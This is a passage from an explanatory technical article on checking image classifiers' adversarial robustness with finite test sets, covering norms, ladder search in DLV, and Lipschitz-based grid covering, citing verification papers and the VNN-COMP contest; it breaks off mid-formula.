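# Checking adversarial robustness with a finite set of input manipulations

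## Perturbation regions and the finite sets meant to replace them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers that make up an image through layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each class, then choose the class with the highest score. A network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify an altered copy that a person can hardly tell from the original. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made small changes to pictures of cars, after which a highly trained network labelled them as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, by Wu, Wicker and colleagues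 (2018), altering a few pixels is enough to change how a network classifies a traffic sign, from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

A classifier is robust at an input if no allowed change to that input alters the classifier's output. This is hard to check because there are usually infinitely many allowed changes, or at least too many to try. One group of methods runs the network on a finite set of altered inputs, but the harder part is justifying the claim that the result holds for all the others.

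### The region and its norms

The perturbation region is the set of inputs near a given input that should all receive the same class. Huang and colleagues let the user specify the region, and they assume that a human observer would put everything inside it in one class. No analysis of the network can confirm that assumption. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) explain that a proof about a negligibly small region is little evidence of how robust the network is. They add that if the region is too large, some of the altered inputs differ so much from the original that another class may be the right answer.

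Researchers measure how close a changed image is to the original with a norm, a rule that turns the change into a single number. If one pixel gets brighter by 3 grey levels, another gets darker by 4, and the rest stay the same, the L1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 3 + 4 = 7. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4. L0 counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed, so its value here is 2.

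The region depends heavily on the choice of norm. Suppose only two pixels can change, in whole grey levels, and both start well away from black and white. Then 41 inputs lie within distance 4 of the original under L1, 49 under L2 and 81 under L-infinity. Under L0, by contrast, even a distance of 1 lets one pixel change from black to white. Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees for the other three norms and state that the results do not extend to L0. According to Meng and colleagues, L-infinity is the usual choice in verification. The examples below use it. It lets every pixel change independently up to the same limit, so the region is a box.

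The boxes in current use are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports on an annual contest among programs that prove properties of networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One set of its image problems uses L-infinity radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, which in an ordinary 8-bit image means 1, 2 or 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. Each check covers one image, so assessing a whole network requires checking many. One network used in these problems classifies 57.19% of its test images correctly, and at radius 8/255 a leading verifier could certify only 35.49%.

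### Verification, falsification and what a check can promise

One misclassified input in the region is enough to falsify robustness, and anyone can check such an input by running the network on it. Verifying robustness means proving that no such input exists, so the proof has to account for the whole region. A search that finds no misclassified input therefore verifies robustness only if it was exhaustive or if a further argument covers the inputs it skipped.

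Adversarial examples and robustness proofs both bound the maximum safe radius, the distance from an input to its nearest misclassified neighbour. An adversarial example at distance 5 shows that this radius is at most 5, and a proof that the region of radius 3 contains no adversarial examples shows that it is greater than 3. Attacks alone give only the upper bound, which Wu and colleagues warn may be loose.

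A check is sound if it never labels a region safe when the region contains a misclassified input. It is complete if it can prove every safe region safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "safe" is complete. Achieving both takes a lot of computation because verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method runs in a manageable time on every large case. In practice, as Meng and colleagues observe, designers give up soundness, completeness or the guarantee of finishing in reasonable time, and recent tools are commonly incomplete.

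The 2026 contest gives some idea of how much incompleteness limits a verifier. One entry, the deliberately minimal SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the network's scores, and answers "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to decide. The winner, α,β-CROWN, continues by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones. On the 3,373 problems of the main track (not all of them about images), SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Incompleteness does not explain the whole gap in proofs, since SuperSimple has results on only 17 of the benchmarks and the winner on 24. Even so, a simple tool seems to come close to the winner in finding failures but not in proving that there are none.

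The contest's scoring gives the most weight to soundness. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. SobolBox, an entry that samples points and then refines the most promising ones, can still report that a property holds, but its developer calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

### How many inputs a small region holds

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each with a whole-number value from 0 to 255. If every pixel can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, a pixel has 17 possible values (8 above, 8 below and the original), and the region contains 17^784 images, or roughly 10^964. Pixels close to black or white have fewer possible values. A fully black pixel can only get brighter, which leaves it 9 values, but even if every pixel were black, the region would still contain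 about 10^748 images.

These figures assume that pixels take whole-number values. Networks also accept fractions, and Wu and colleagues treat each pixel value as a real number between 0 and 1, so changing even one pixel gives infinitely many possible inputs. Also, 784 dimensions is not large by present standards. The problems that Ladner and colleagues list range from networks with a few inputs, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 5, to an image classifier with 150,528 and an aerospace network with about 1.2 million.

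### Reaching every input is different from accounting for it

A manipulation is an operation that turns one input into another. An atomic manipulation changes one input dimension by one step, up or down. The 784-pixel image has two for each pixel, or 1,568 in all, and applying them repeatedly can produce all 17^784 images in the region. The farthest images take 6,272 steps, 8 for each pixel. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed step size, every manipulation can be built from a finite sequence of atomic ones. A generating set is a set of manipulations whose repeated application reaches every point of a grid.

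It is tempting to test the 1,568 generators, find that none of them changes the class, and conclude that the region is safe. The conclusion does not follow, and two pixels are enough to show why. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and +1 grey level, and suppose that the lead of the correct class over its only rival is

1 − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1).

The operation max(0, …), called ReLU, is the most common non-linear step in neural networks. The lead is 1 for the original image and stays at 1 when either pixel alone is brightened or darkened by one level, so all four atomic manipulations pass. Brightening both pixels together changes the lead to 1 − 2 = −1, so the rival class wins, even though none of the single manipulations changed the lead.

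Wu and colleagues illustrate the same situation with an image whose nearest adversarial example lies two pixels away, so every one-pixel change is safe. Testing pairs of pixels as well would catch that case. For the 784-pixel image, there are 1,227,744 ways to move two different pixels by one step each, and passing all of those tests would not show whether changing three pixels is safe.

The argument for safety needs a covering set, which is a finite set of points or cases such that every allowed perturbation is accounted for by at least one of them. If pixels take only whole-number values, the two-pixel example has a covering set of nine points, one for each combination of −1, 0 and +1, and the ninth exposes the failure. For the full image, the same method gives a covering set of 17^784 variants, which is too many to check.

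Smaller covering sets exist when something is known about the network. In the two-pixel example, the lead never rises as a or b increases, so the point where both equal +1 is the worst in the whole region, including fractional values, and one test there is enough. If a two-class network had no ReLU steps and its lead were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the effects of separate changes would add up, and the 1,568 single tests would be enough to calculate the worst case. A covering set therefore always consists of a set of tests and a reason why the untested inputs cannot behave worse. Reasons as convenient as these two are seldom available for networks in actual use.

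### Margin and rate of change

A grid of test points can also miss misclassifications that lie between the points. Suppose a single pixel can change by an amount a between −1 and +1 grey levels, and the lead of the correct class is 1 − 10 × max(0, 0.2 − |a − 0.5|). The lead is 1 at −1, 0 and +1, but it falls to −1 at a = 0.5, and the network misclassifies everything between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing the three whole-number changes proves the region safe if the pixel can take only whole grey levels, but not if it can take fractions. Meng and colleagues raise this objection to discretisation, which replaces a continuous region with separate points. If the points are too coarse, the check can overlook a violation and so loses soundness. Huang and colleagues defend discretisation for images, arguing that digital pixels are already discrete.

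Two quantities help to decide how far a test result extends beyond the point tested. The margin is the score of the assigned class minus the highest score of any other class, which is what "lead" has meant so far. While it stays positive, the class cannot change. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. In symbols, if N(x, c) is the score that the network gives to class c on input x, then a Lipschitz constant L for that class satisfies

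|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Since the margin is the difference between two scores, it can shrink at most as fast as their two constants added together.

In the one-pixel example, the margin changes by at most 10 per grey level, so a margin of 1 at a tested point guarantees that the class stays the same within 0.1 of a level on either side. Tests one level apart therefore leave most of the interval between them unchecked, and the misclassified stretch is in that unchecked part.

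### Four ways to a usable covering set

Huang and colleagues move through the region in pixel-sized steps along ladders, which are sequences of inputs that end when the next step would leave the region. Each step must be a minimal manipulation, so small that no third class can appear between its two ends. Wu and colleagues lay a uniform grid over the region and use the margin and the Lipschitz constant to decide how fine it must be. A third approach narrows the family of perturbations until a few cases cover all of it. The closest match in the 2026 contest is a group of problems called MetaRoom, which are based on a camera that shifts along one axis or turns about another. The fourth approach replaces chosen points with either whole subregions or random samples. The leading contest tools handle subregions by computing bounds on the network's output over each whole subregion at once. Random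 samples give a statement of probability instead of a proof.

The views differ in how much computation they require, which is still a problem for the best tools. With 1,000 seconds for each check, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 image checks undecided. The views also differ in how closely they match the running program. Many proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds its numbers, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the boundary between two classes can change class depending on how the computer rounds.

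## The view that pixel-sized steps make a finite search exhaustive

Huang and colleagues' method relies on pixels in a digital image taking only whole-number values. A search that moves through the perturbation region one grey level at a time and tries every combination of these steps visits every image in the region, so it cannot miss a misclassification. Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), uses a faster version of this search and reports the network as safe for the chosen settings if it finds no misclassified image.

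Even a small region holds far too many images to test one by one, and Huang and colleagues call exploration in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical". DLV therefore starts with larger steps and gradually makes them finer. Larger steps skip some inputs, so the theory behind the tool has to establish when skipping them is safe.

### Manipulations as boxes

Suppose a manipulation brightens one pixel by 2 levels and darkens another by 3. On a chart with one axis for each pixel, the original image and the altered one are opposite corners of a rectangle. The rectangle contains every image that changes each pixel part of the way. Huang and colleagues represent every manipulation as a box like this, with one dimension for each pixel. If the manipulation leaves a pixel unchanged, the box has no thickness in that pixel's dimension.

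A set of manipulations is valid at an image if their boxes together surround the image, so that a small enough change in any direction ends up inside one of them. For two pixels, the four atomic manipulations are not a valid set because each box is only a line segment, and the four segments form a cross with empty space between the arms. A valid set can be made from four manipulations that each change both pixels, one for each combination of brighter and darker. With n pixels there are 2^n such combinations and each needs its own box, so a valid set for a 784-pixel image has at least 2^784 members, or about 10^236.

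A manipulation δ that turns the image x into δ(x) is minimal if its box contains no stopping point whose class differs from the classes of both x and δ(x). A point in the box is a stopping point if one manipulation takes x to it and another takes it to δ(x). The definition allows x and δ(x) to have different classes, because testing them reveals that change. If they have the same class, minimality rules out every other class inside the box. Testing x and δ(x) is therefore enough to find out whether the class changes anywhere in the box.

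When pixels take only whole levels, an atomic manipulation of one level is always minimal, because its box contains only its two ends. Other one-level manipulations may not be. For example, if a manipulation brightens two pixels by one level each, its box has four whole-level images at its corners, and only two of them are its ends. Suppose the network assigns a different class when exactly one of the two pixels is brighter. Both ends then keep the original class but the other two corners do not, so the manipulation is not minimal. DLV's search still reaches those two corners because its set also includes the manipulations that change only one of the two pixels.

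### Ladders and zero variation

A single manipulation usually goes only part of the way to the edge of the region, so the search uses ladders to apply several in sequence. In the earlier two-pixel example, where only brightening both pixels changes the class, one ladder brightens the first pixel and then brightens the second pixel of the altered image. The class changes only after the second step.

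A useful set of ladders must be both complete and covering. The set is complete if, wherever a ladder could continue in several ways, it contains a ladder for each of them. Ladders that share their early steps then form a tree, with a branch at each point for every available manipulation. (Completeness of a ladder set differs from completeness of a check.) The set is covering if the boxes along all its ladders together contain the whole region. Huang and colleagues point out that many attack methods follow a single path, in which each altered image determines the next. Such a path is a tree without branches, and it does not cover the region.

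The search then counts class changes. Write diff(x, y) = 0 if the network gives x and y the same class, and 1 if it does not. For a ladder x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the sum

diff(x₀, x₁) + diff(x₁, x₂) + diff(x₂, x₃) + …

is the number of times the class changes along the way. The total variation of the region is the largest such sum over all the ladders. Huang and colleagues adapt the idea from bounded variation, a concept in mathematical analysis that limits how much a function can go up and down. If the total variation is zero, no ladder ever changes class. They call a network safe with respect to a set of manipulations if the region has zero variation over a set of ladders that is both complete and covering.

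### Why a clean search needs minimal steps

Two theorems connect zero variation with the safety of the region itself.

If the region is safe, it is also safe under any set of manipulations whose ladders meet the two conditions. Every point on a ladder lies inside the region by definition, so if all points in the region have the same class, neighbouring points on a ladder do too. Every term in the sum is then 0, and so is the total variation. Conversely, a class change on any ladder proves that the region is unsafe, whatever the size of the steps.

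Conversely, if the manipulations are minimal, safety under them implies safety of the whole region. The argument starts with an arbitrary point y in the region, tested or not.

1. The ladder set is covering, so y lies in the box of some manipulation that starts from a point on a ladder.
2. The ladder set is complete, so some ladder takes exactly that step, and the search has tested both of its ends.
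3. The region has zero variation, so the class never changed on the way from the original image to those two ends, and both have the original class.
4. The manipulation is minimal and its ends have the same class, so every point in its box has that class, including y.

Since y could be any point in the region, the whole region is safe. Without minimality, the argument stops after the third step, and the class of y remains unknown even though the tested points all have the right class.

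In the earlier one-pixel example, the network was wrong only between two whole grey levels. The step from 0 to +1 is minimal if pixels take only whole levels, but not if they can take fractions. The tests are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the step is minimal.

Anyone using steps larger than one unit would have to show that they are minimal. Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and that for a deep network even deciding whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable. This is because showing that a box contains no other class requires knowing the class of everything in the box, which is the original verification problem on a smaller region. The theorem therefore turns one large problem into many small ones of the same kind, except where the steps are so short that the boxes are empty.

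### Refining the steps layer by layer

DLV addresses this by repeatedly refining the steps, both inside the network and among the pixels. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron in the layer. A manipulation can change activations just as it changes pixels, and the rest of the network then computes a class from the changed values. Huang and colleagues worked with hidden layers, those between the input and the output, because researchers believe that deeper layers gradually rearrange images until a simple linear rule can separate the classes.

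The user picks a layer to start from. DLV sets up a region around the image's activations in that layer, chooses a set of manipulations and searches for a class change. If it finds one, it reports an adversarial example. If not, it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, then repeats the search in the next layer with a new region and new manipulations. It stops at a layer fixed in advance or when time runs out.

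The regions and manipulations of neighbouring layers must be compatible. The deeper region, mapped back through the network, must contain the shallower one, so that the search doesn't lose any part of the region. The manipulations must also match. When a step in one layer changes the activations from P to Q, the network maps these to P′ and Q′ in the next layer. The deeper manipulations refine the step if some sequence of them leads from P′ exactly to Q′.

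A third theorem uses this second condition to show that a network that is safe under the deeper manipulations is also safe under the shallower ones they refine. If the step from P to Q changed the class, P′ and Q′ would also have different classes, because the network computes the class of P from P′ and the class of Q from Q′. Two neighbouring points on the path from P′ to Q′ would then have different classes, and the search in the deeper layer would have found them. Searching a deeper layer is therefore at least as strict as searching the shallower one, but it does not make the deeper steps minimal, and points between them remain untested.

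A different result applies to whole regions and does not require minimal steps. If every point in the deeper region has the same class, then so does every point in the shallower region, provided the map back between the layers is an exact inverse. A proof about a deep layer could therefore extend to the pixels. But the ladder search would first have to prove that the entire deep region is safe, which requires minimal steps in the deep layer.

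Searching over a network's internal activations can also produce false alarms. In the network that Huang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, 784 pixels determine 21,632 activations in the first layer, so almost no freely chosen combination of those activations corresponds to an image. A change of class found this way is a real failure only if an allowed image produces the activations, so the tool has to work backwards from them to an input. It uses Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to reverse piecewise linear layers such as ReLU. If the user has not specified a region of pixels, the method can accept any input that produces those activations and that the network classifies differently from the original. Such an input is misclassified only if a person would still put it in the original class.

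### The relaxed version that the tool runs

Huang and colleagues found that requiring a sequence of deeper steps to arrive exactly at Q′ easily forces the steps to become very small, which raises the number of tests beyond what they could feasibly run. DLV therefore uses a weaker condition with a precision ε, which the user sets. The point Q′ may lie anywhere in the box between the last two points of the sequence, as long as those two points are no more than ε apart. In the experiments, ε was 0.1 for a small demonstration network and 1.0 for the image networks.

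The relaxed condition weakens the link between the layers. The argument for the third theorem relied on a path that ended at Q′, but the search may now test a point on either side of Q′ and never test Q′. If both points have the original class and Q′ does not, the deeper search finds no class change even though the shallower step caused one. Ruling this out requires the minimality assumption again: if the ends of the box around Q′ have the same class, so does every point in the box. A smaller ε shrinks the box but does not remove the need for this assumption.

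### Nine tests that all pass in an unsafe region

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network small enough to draw. It takes the two coordinates of a point and classifies the point as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. After training on 5,000 points, its accuracy is more than 99%.

The point under test is (3.59, 1.11), and the step is 1.0 in each direction. The region is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 on one axis and from 0.11 to 2.11 on the other. Each coordinate can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 points including the original. The other eight are the corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. The network gives all nine the same class, so it counts as safe with respect to these manipulations. But the square also contains untested points to which the network gives the other class. An untested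 point can be as far as √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, from the nearest tested point.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer. It selects 2 of the 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19, and lets their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. The new test points, mapped back to the original square, fall in different places from the nine old ones. One of them has the other class, so the refined search has found the failure that the first search missed.

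The example partly supports the method, since refinement did uncover a real class change, but it also includes a clean result that was wrong. If the search had ended at the input layer, DLV would have reported that the network was safe for the region and manipulations it had tried. It would have reported the same at the hidden layer if the test points there had also missed the class change. A clean result therefore doesn't show whether the search has refined far enough.

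The coordinates in this example are also real numbers, so they have no smallest step, and 1.0 was a chosen setting. The same square would need 25 tests with a step of 0.5 and 441 with a step of 0.1. A finer grid shrinks the gaps but never removes them, and the step is not minimal until it is smaller than the details of the network's boundary near the point.

### What the image experiments searched

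The image experiments date from 2016 and 2017, ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and used similar settings. DLV started in a hidden layer and selected a limited number of activations, which the paper calls dimensions. It chose those with values farthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information about the image. The step was 1.0, and the region extended one step each way, so each selected activation had three test values. DLV left the layer's other activations unchanged.

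This selection rule makes sense for an attack. Huang and colleagues report that in networks with thousands of dimensions, they could often find an adversarial example quickly by changing only about a dozen of them. But the rule leaves a large gap in a proof, because the search never changes activations close to the average, which may still affect the answer.

The digit network has 600,810 trainable parameters and classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with more than 99% accuracy. DLV worked with at most 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first layer, or about 0.7%. For most of the images it found a class change within 100 changed activations, and for some it needed fewer than 30. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes.

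The researchers also limited the search to 40 changed activations, about 0.2% of the first layer. In that setting DLV went through every layer as far as the output and reported the network safe at each one from the first hidden layer on. With three values each, 40 activations have 3^40 combinations, or about 1.2 × 10^19, far more than a laptop can test one by one. DLV makes the number manageable by dividing the activations into groups of five that it treats as independent. The safety claim also applies only to the chosen manipulations. It would apply to the region only if the steps were minimal, and even then the region would consist of first-layer activations, with no stated limit on how far each pixel may move.

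A series of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, shows how narrow such a result can be. Using a network with 1,250,858 parameters, Huang and colleagues raised the number of changed first-layer activations from 25 to 145 in steps of 20 and mapped the edge of each region back to an image. Only the last image, at 145 activations, changed class, and the network classified it as a truck. The absence of a class change at 125 activations therefore did not guarantee the same at 145. People can see the alterations in these images, so the assumption that a human observer would keep the original label matters here too.

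The largest network was VGG16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 138,357,544 parameters. DLV started in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 activations, and could change up to 20,000. It tried two photographs of street signs and changed the class of one to "bird house" by changing 6,346 activations. It found no class change for the other with 20,000 and reported the image safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that this sign would need more complex manipulations involving more neurons. That may be right, but the search covered only about 0.6% of the second layer. A class change could also come from the other 99.4%, or from values between the three that DLV tried.

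A later version of the paper adds German traffic signs, with up to 1,000 first-layer activations, and a comparison with two attacks on 500 MNIST images. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of methods that could support the approval of safety-critical systems, explains how these two kinds of attack work. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel, then shifts the whole image by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and changes the most influential pixels. Both try to produce misclassified images, so the comparison measures how well DLV falsifies robustness. A high success rate would not be evidence that DLV can be trusted when it finds no misclassified image.

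The later version also lets the user either follow one path chosen by a heuristic or explore several paths with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses repeated trial runs to decide which branches to try next. Either method can find a valid adversarial example, but the proof of safety depends on searching the full tree of ladders, and a single path leaves the other branches untested.

### Whether refinement comes to an end

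Meng and colleagues use DLV as their example of discretisation. They argue that the test points have to capture the key points of the network's possible outputs, such as the corners that mark the outer limits of a hidden layer's values. Otherwise, the search can miss a violation. Whether the search succeeds depends on how fine the steps are and on whether the computation in each layer is convex.

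An input is misclassified when a rival class has a positive lead over the correct one. If this lead is a convex function of the inputs, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, its highest value in a box is always at a corner, so testing the corners is enough. In a neural network, the lead is generally not convex. In the one-pixel example, it is negative at both ends of the step and rises above zero in the middle. Meng and colleagues single out networks with sigmoid or tanh, two S-shaped alternatives to ReLU, but ReLU networks can also compute a bump of this kind.

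Huang and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm that a set of manipulations is minimal. But they answer the objection that the grid may be too coarse by noting that each layer refines the steps of the one before, and that "in discrete settings, this process can be bounded from below by the unit step". Once the steps reach that size, no other points remain between the test points, so it no longer matters whether the computation is convex.

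The reply is correct for a search at the input layer that changes pixel values in whole levels. The only remaining objection is the number of images the search must check.

The image experiments started in hidden layers, where no natural unit step exists, so they did not work this way. Suppose a neuron adds 0.3 for each grey level of one pixel and 0.5 for each grey level of another. Brightening the first pixel by two levels and darkening the second by one moves the neuron by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The possible images still produce only finitely many activations, but the spacing between them depends on the weights and becomes finer and less regular as more pixels contribute. A search would have to use those weights and work through the combinations of pixels to find where its refinement could stop.

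The steps in the experiments were also large compared with the effect of changing a pixel by one grey level. In the digit network, pixel values range from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. If a neuron gives a pixel a weight of 0.5, a change of one level moves the neuron's value by about 0.002. DLV's step of 1.0 is 510 times as large. The refinement procedure would not correct this, because it only requires later layers to refine the steps of the starting layer. When the search starts in the first hidden layer, no condition ties that layer's steps to a single grey level. The experiments on digits, CIFAR-10 images and photographs therefore did not use the unit step that justifies the method in theory.

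Meng and colleagues also deny that discretisation guarantees completeness. An ideal ladder search is complete, because no ladder inside a safe region can change class, so a search that finishes will always report the region safe. But the guarantee fails in practice for two reasons. A search over a large region may not finish, and a hidden-layer region may include activations that no allowed image produces. A class change among those activations can stop the tool from proving that a safe region of pixels is safe.

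Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. Huang and colleagues connect minimality with completeness, meaning that the search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. In verification, a tool that misses an adversarial example and reports the region safe is called unsound. Both terms concern the guarantee that no adversarial example is missed, and that guarantee depends on minimal steps.

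The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* groups DLV with tools that combine layer-by-layer analysis with search, and it helps explain why that guarantee is so fragile.

That 2019 survey also covers ReluVal, a tool that calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole subregion and splits the subregion if the bounds are too loose. ReluVal's proofs rest on these bounds, and it runs the network on single points only to look for counterexamples. DLV relies on tests of single points for its proofs as well, so the proofs don't cover any gaps between the tested points.

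The 2021 survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* rates DLV more favourably than Meng and colleagues do. Its overview of verification methods marks DLV as both sound and complete and lists it as handling networks with more than 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for Reluplex, another tool marked as sound and complete. Both parts of the DLV entry have a basis in the original paper, but they describe different searches. DLV's soundness and completeness apply to an exhaustive search with minimal steps. The 138 million parameters are those of VGG16, where DLV changed at most 20,000 of 3.2 million activations in one layer, in steps that nobody had shown to be minimal. Huang and colleagues do not claim that the VGG16 search was sound and complete, and they conclude that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive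 complexity for larger images".

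## The view that a bound on the network's rate of change makes a grid sufficient

Huang and colleagues had no practical way to check that a step was short enough to rule out another class between its ends. A Lipschitz constant provides one by bounding how fast the network's scores can change. If a tested point has a large margin, every input close to it must have the same class, including inputs with fractional pixel values. Enough such points, spread over the perturbation region, determine the class of every input in it.

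### From one tested point to a ball

Suppose the network gives an input class y with margin g. Let L_y be the Lipschitz constant for the score of y, and L_c the constant for the score of a rival class c. The lead of y over c shrinks by at most L_y + L_c per unit of distance, so the class cannot change at any distance below

r = g / (L_y + L_c),

where c is the rival with the largest constant. The inputs within r of the tested point form a ball, which is the mathematical name for all points within a fixed distance of a centre.

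If the margin is 0.4 and the constant is 5 for every class, r is 0.4/10 = 0.04. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.04 is about 10 grey levels. If the constants are for L-infinity, testing the original image is enough to prove the region of radius 8/255 safe, so that image alone is a covering set.

A single constant for the whole list of scores can give a larger radius than separate constants for each score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, uses the straight-line distance between two lists of scores. If that distance is at most L per unit of L2 change in the input, a margin of g gives a radius of g/(√2 × L). Bounding each score's change by L separately and adding the two bounds would give only g/(2L). The radius is larger with the single constant because two scores cannot both change by L when the whole list moves a distance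 of L. The margin shrinks most when one score falls and the other rises by L/√2 each, which reduces it by √2 × L. With the L-infinity distance between lists, each score can change by the full L, so the divisor is 2L.

An error in the divisor makes the proof unsound. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, state that under L-infinity a margin above Kε/2 guarantees robustness up to radius ε, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. A network with one input x and two scores, x and −x, shows that this threshold is too low. Its constant is 1, and at x = 0.3 its margin is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for ε = 1. But the class changes when x drops below 0, which is only 0.3 away. The correct threshold is 2Kε, four times as high.

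The size of the margin means little without the constants. Multiplying every score by 10 makes both the margin and the constants ten times as large, so the radius stays the same.

### Covering the region with a grid

For most networks, the ball around the original image is much smaller than the region, so the proof needs more test points. Wu and colleagues place them on a uniform grid centred on the original image, with neighbouring points a grid step τ apart in each dimension. The farthest an input can be from its nearest grid point is half the diagonal of a grid cell. With n input dimensions, the diagonal D is

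- nτ under L1,
- √n × τ under L2,
- τ under L-infinity.

The balls around the grid points leave no gaps if each has a radius of at least D/2. The condition on the grid is therefore

D ≤ 2g / (L_y + L_c)

at each grid point, with g, y and c taken at that point. If every grid point has the original class and meets the condition, the whole region is safe.

When the region is not safe, the grid still gives an estimate of the maximum safe radius. Call that radius R, and let R_grid be the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified grid point. Wu and colleagues show that

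R_grid − D/2 ≤ R ≤ R_grid.

The right-hand inequality holds because every misclassified grid point is itself a misclassified input, so the nearest misclassified input cannot be farther away than the nearest misclassified grid point. Proving the left-hand inequality takes four steps.

1. Let x* be the nearest misclassified input, at distance R.
2. Some grid point p lies within D/2 of x*.
3. If p had the original class, the grid condition would give that class to everything within D/2 of p, including x*. So p is misclassified.
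4. The path from the original image to x* and on to p is at most R + D/2 long, so R_grid is at most R + D/2.

This argument covers misclassification into any wrong class. The network may assign p and x* to different wrong classes, so the argument does not bound the distance to the nearest image in one particular class, such as the nearest image that the network classifies as a stop sign.

Wu and colleagues assume that some constant, not necessarily a tight one, bounds the network's rate of change, but they do not calculate the grid's step from a known value of it. Their tool, DeepGame, searches a grid whose step the user chooses, so its error bound holds only if someone has shown that the chosen step meets the condition.

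### How fine the grid has to be

Suppose again that the margin is 0.4 at every grid point and the constant is 5 for every class. The diagonal can then be at most 2 × 0.4/(5 + 5) = 0.08. Under L-infinity the diagonal equals the step, so the step can be as large as 0.08, or about 20 grey levels.

Under L2, the same numbers require a much finer grid. For a 784-pixel image, a grid cell's diagonal is √784 = 28 times the step, so the step can be at most 0.08/28, or about 0.0029, which is less than one grey level (about 0.0039). Such a grid is useless for ordinary digital images, because testing every image with whole grey levels would take fewer points and need no Lipschitz constant. Under L1, the step shrinks to 0.08/784, about one fortieth of a grey level.

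The comparison makes L-infinity look better than it is, because a constant of 5 is a much stronger property under that norm. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a distance of 0.01 under L-infinity but 0.28 under L2. A network with an L2 constant of 5 may therefore have an L-infinity constant as high as 5 × 28 = 140. If the constant is 140 for every class, the largest L-infinity step is 0.8/280, which is 0.0029 again. Changing the norm helps only if the network has a small constant under the new norm.

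### Two repairs to the covering argument

The two checks that follow are this reference's own working and do not come from Wu and colleagues.

Their proof uses only grid points inside the region, and the balls around these points do not always cover it. An example is a two-dimensional L2 region of radius 1 with a grid step of 0.9. The five grid points inside it are the centre and the four points at distance 0.9 along the axes. The ball around each has a radius of half a grid cell's diagonal, which is 0.9 × √2/2, or about 0.636. The point (0.707, 0.707) is on the edge of the region and 0.733 from the nearest of these grid points, so none of the five balls contains it. The grid point (0.9, 0.9) is only 0.273 away but lies outside the region. Adding the grid points just outside the region covers the missing parts. An L-infinity region needs no extra points if its radius is a whole number of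 steps.

Wu and colleagues impose the grid condition on every grid point, including misclassified ones. The error bound would then apply only to regions with no misclassified inputs. The midpoint between two neighbouring grid points is within D/2 of both, so if both meet the condition, both must have the midpoint's class (ties aside). Applying this from neighbour to neighbour shows that every grid point has the original class and that the region contains no misclassified input. Step 3 of the proof uses the condition only for correctly classified points, so it is enough to impose it on those.

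Even the weaker condition often fails in an unsafe region. A correctly classified grid point cannot meet it if the boundary between classes is less than D/2 away, and a finer grid, with its smaller D, usually has such points too. The check can still give a valid lower bound if it treats every grid point with too small a margin as misclassified. The nearest misclassified input must be within D/2 of a grid point that is misclassified or treated as such, so the distance to the nearest of these points, minus D/2, is a safe radius. Only a point that is actually misclassified gives an upper bound, so the gap between the two bounds can be wider than D/2.

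### Placing points where the bound is weakest

A uniform grid uses the same spacing everywhere, even where a large margin would allow wider gaps. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, choose each test point based on the earlier results. Their tool, DeepGO, bounds the lowest value that an output can take over a region. If the output is the correct class's margin over the other classes and its lowest value is above zero, the region is safe.

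The method starts with a single input dimension. Let w be the output, K a Lipschitz constant for it, and a and b two neighbouring tested points. Moving right from a, the output can fall no faster than K per unit, and the same holds moving left from b. The two falling lines meet at

(a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K),

where their height is

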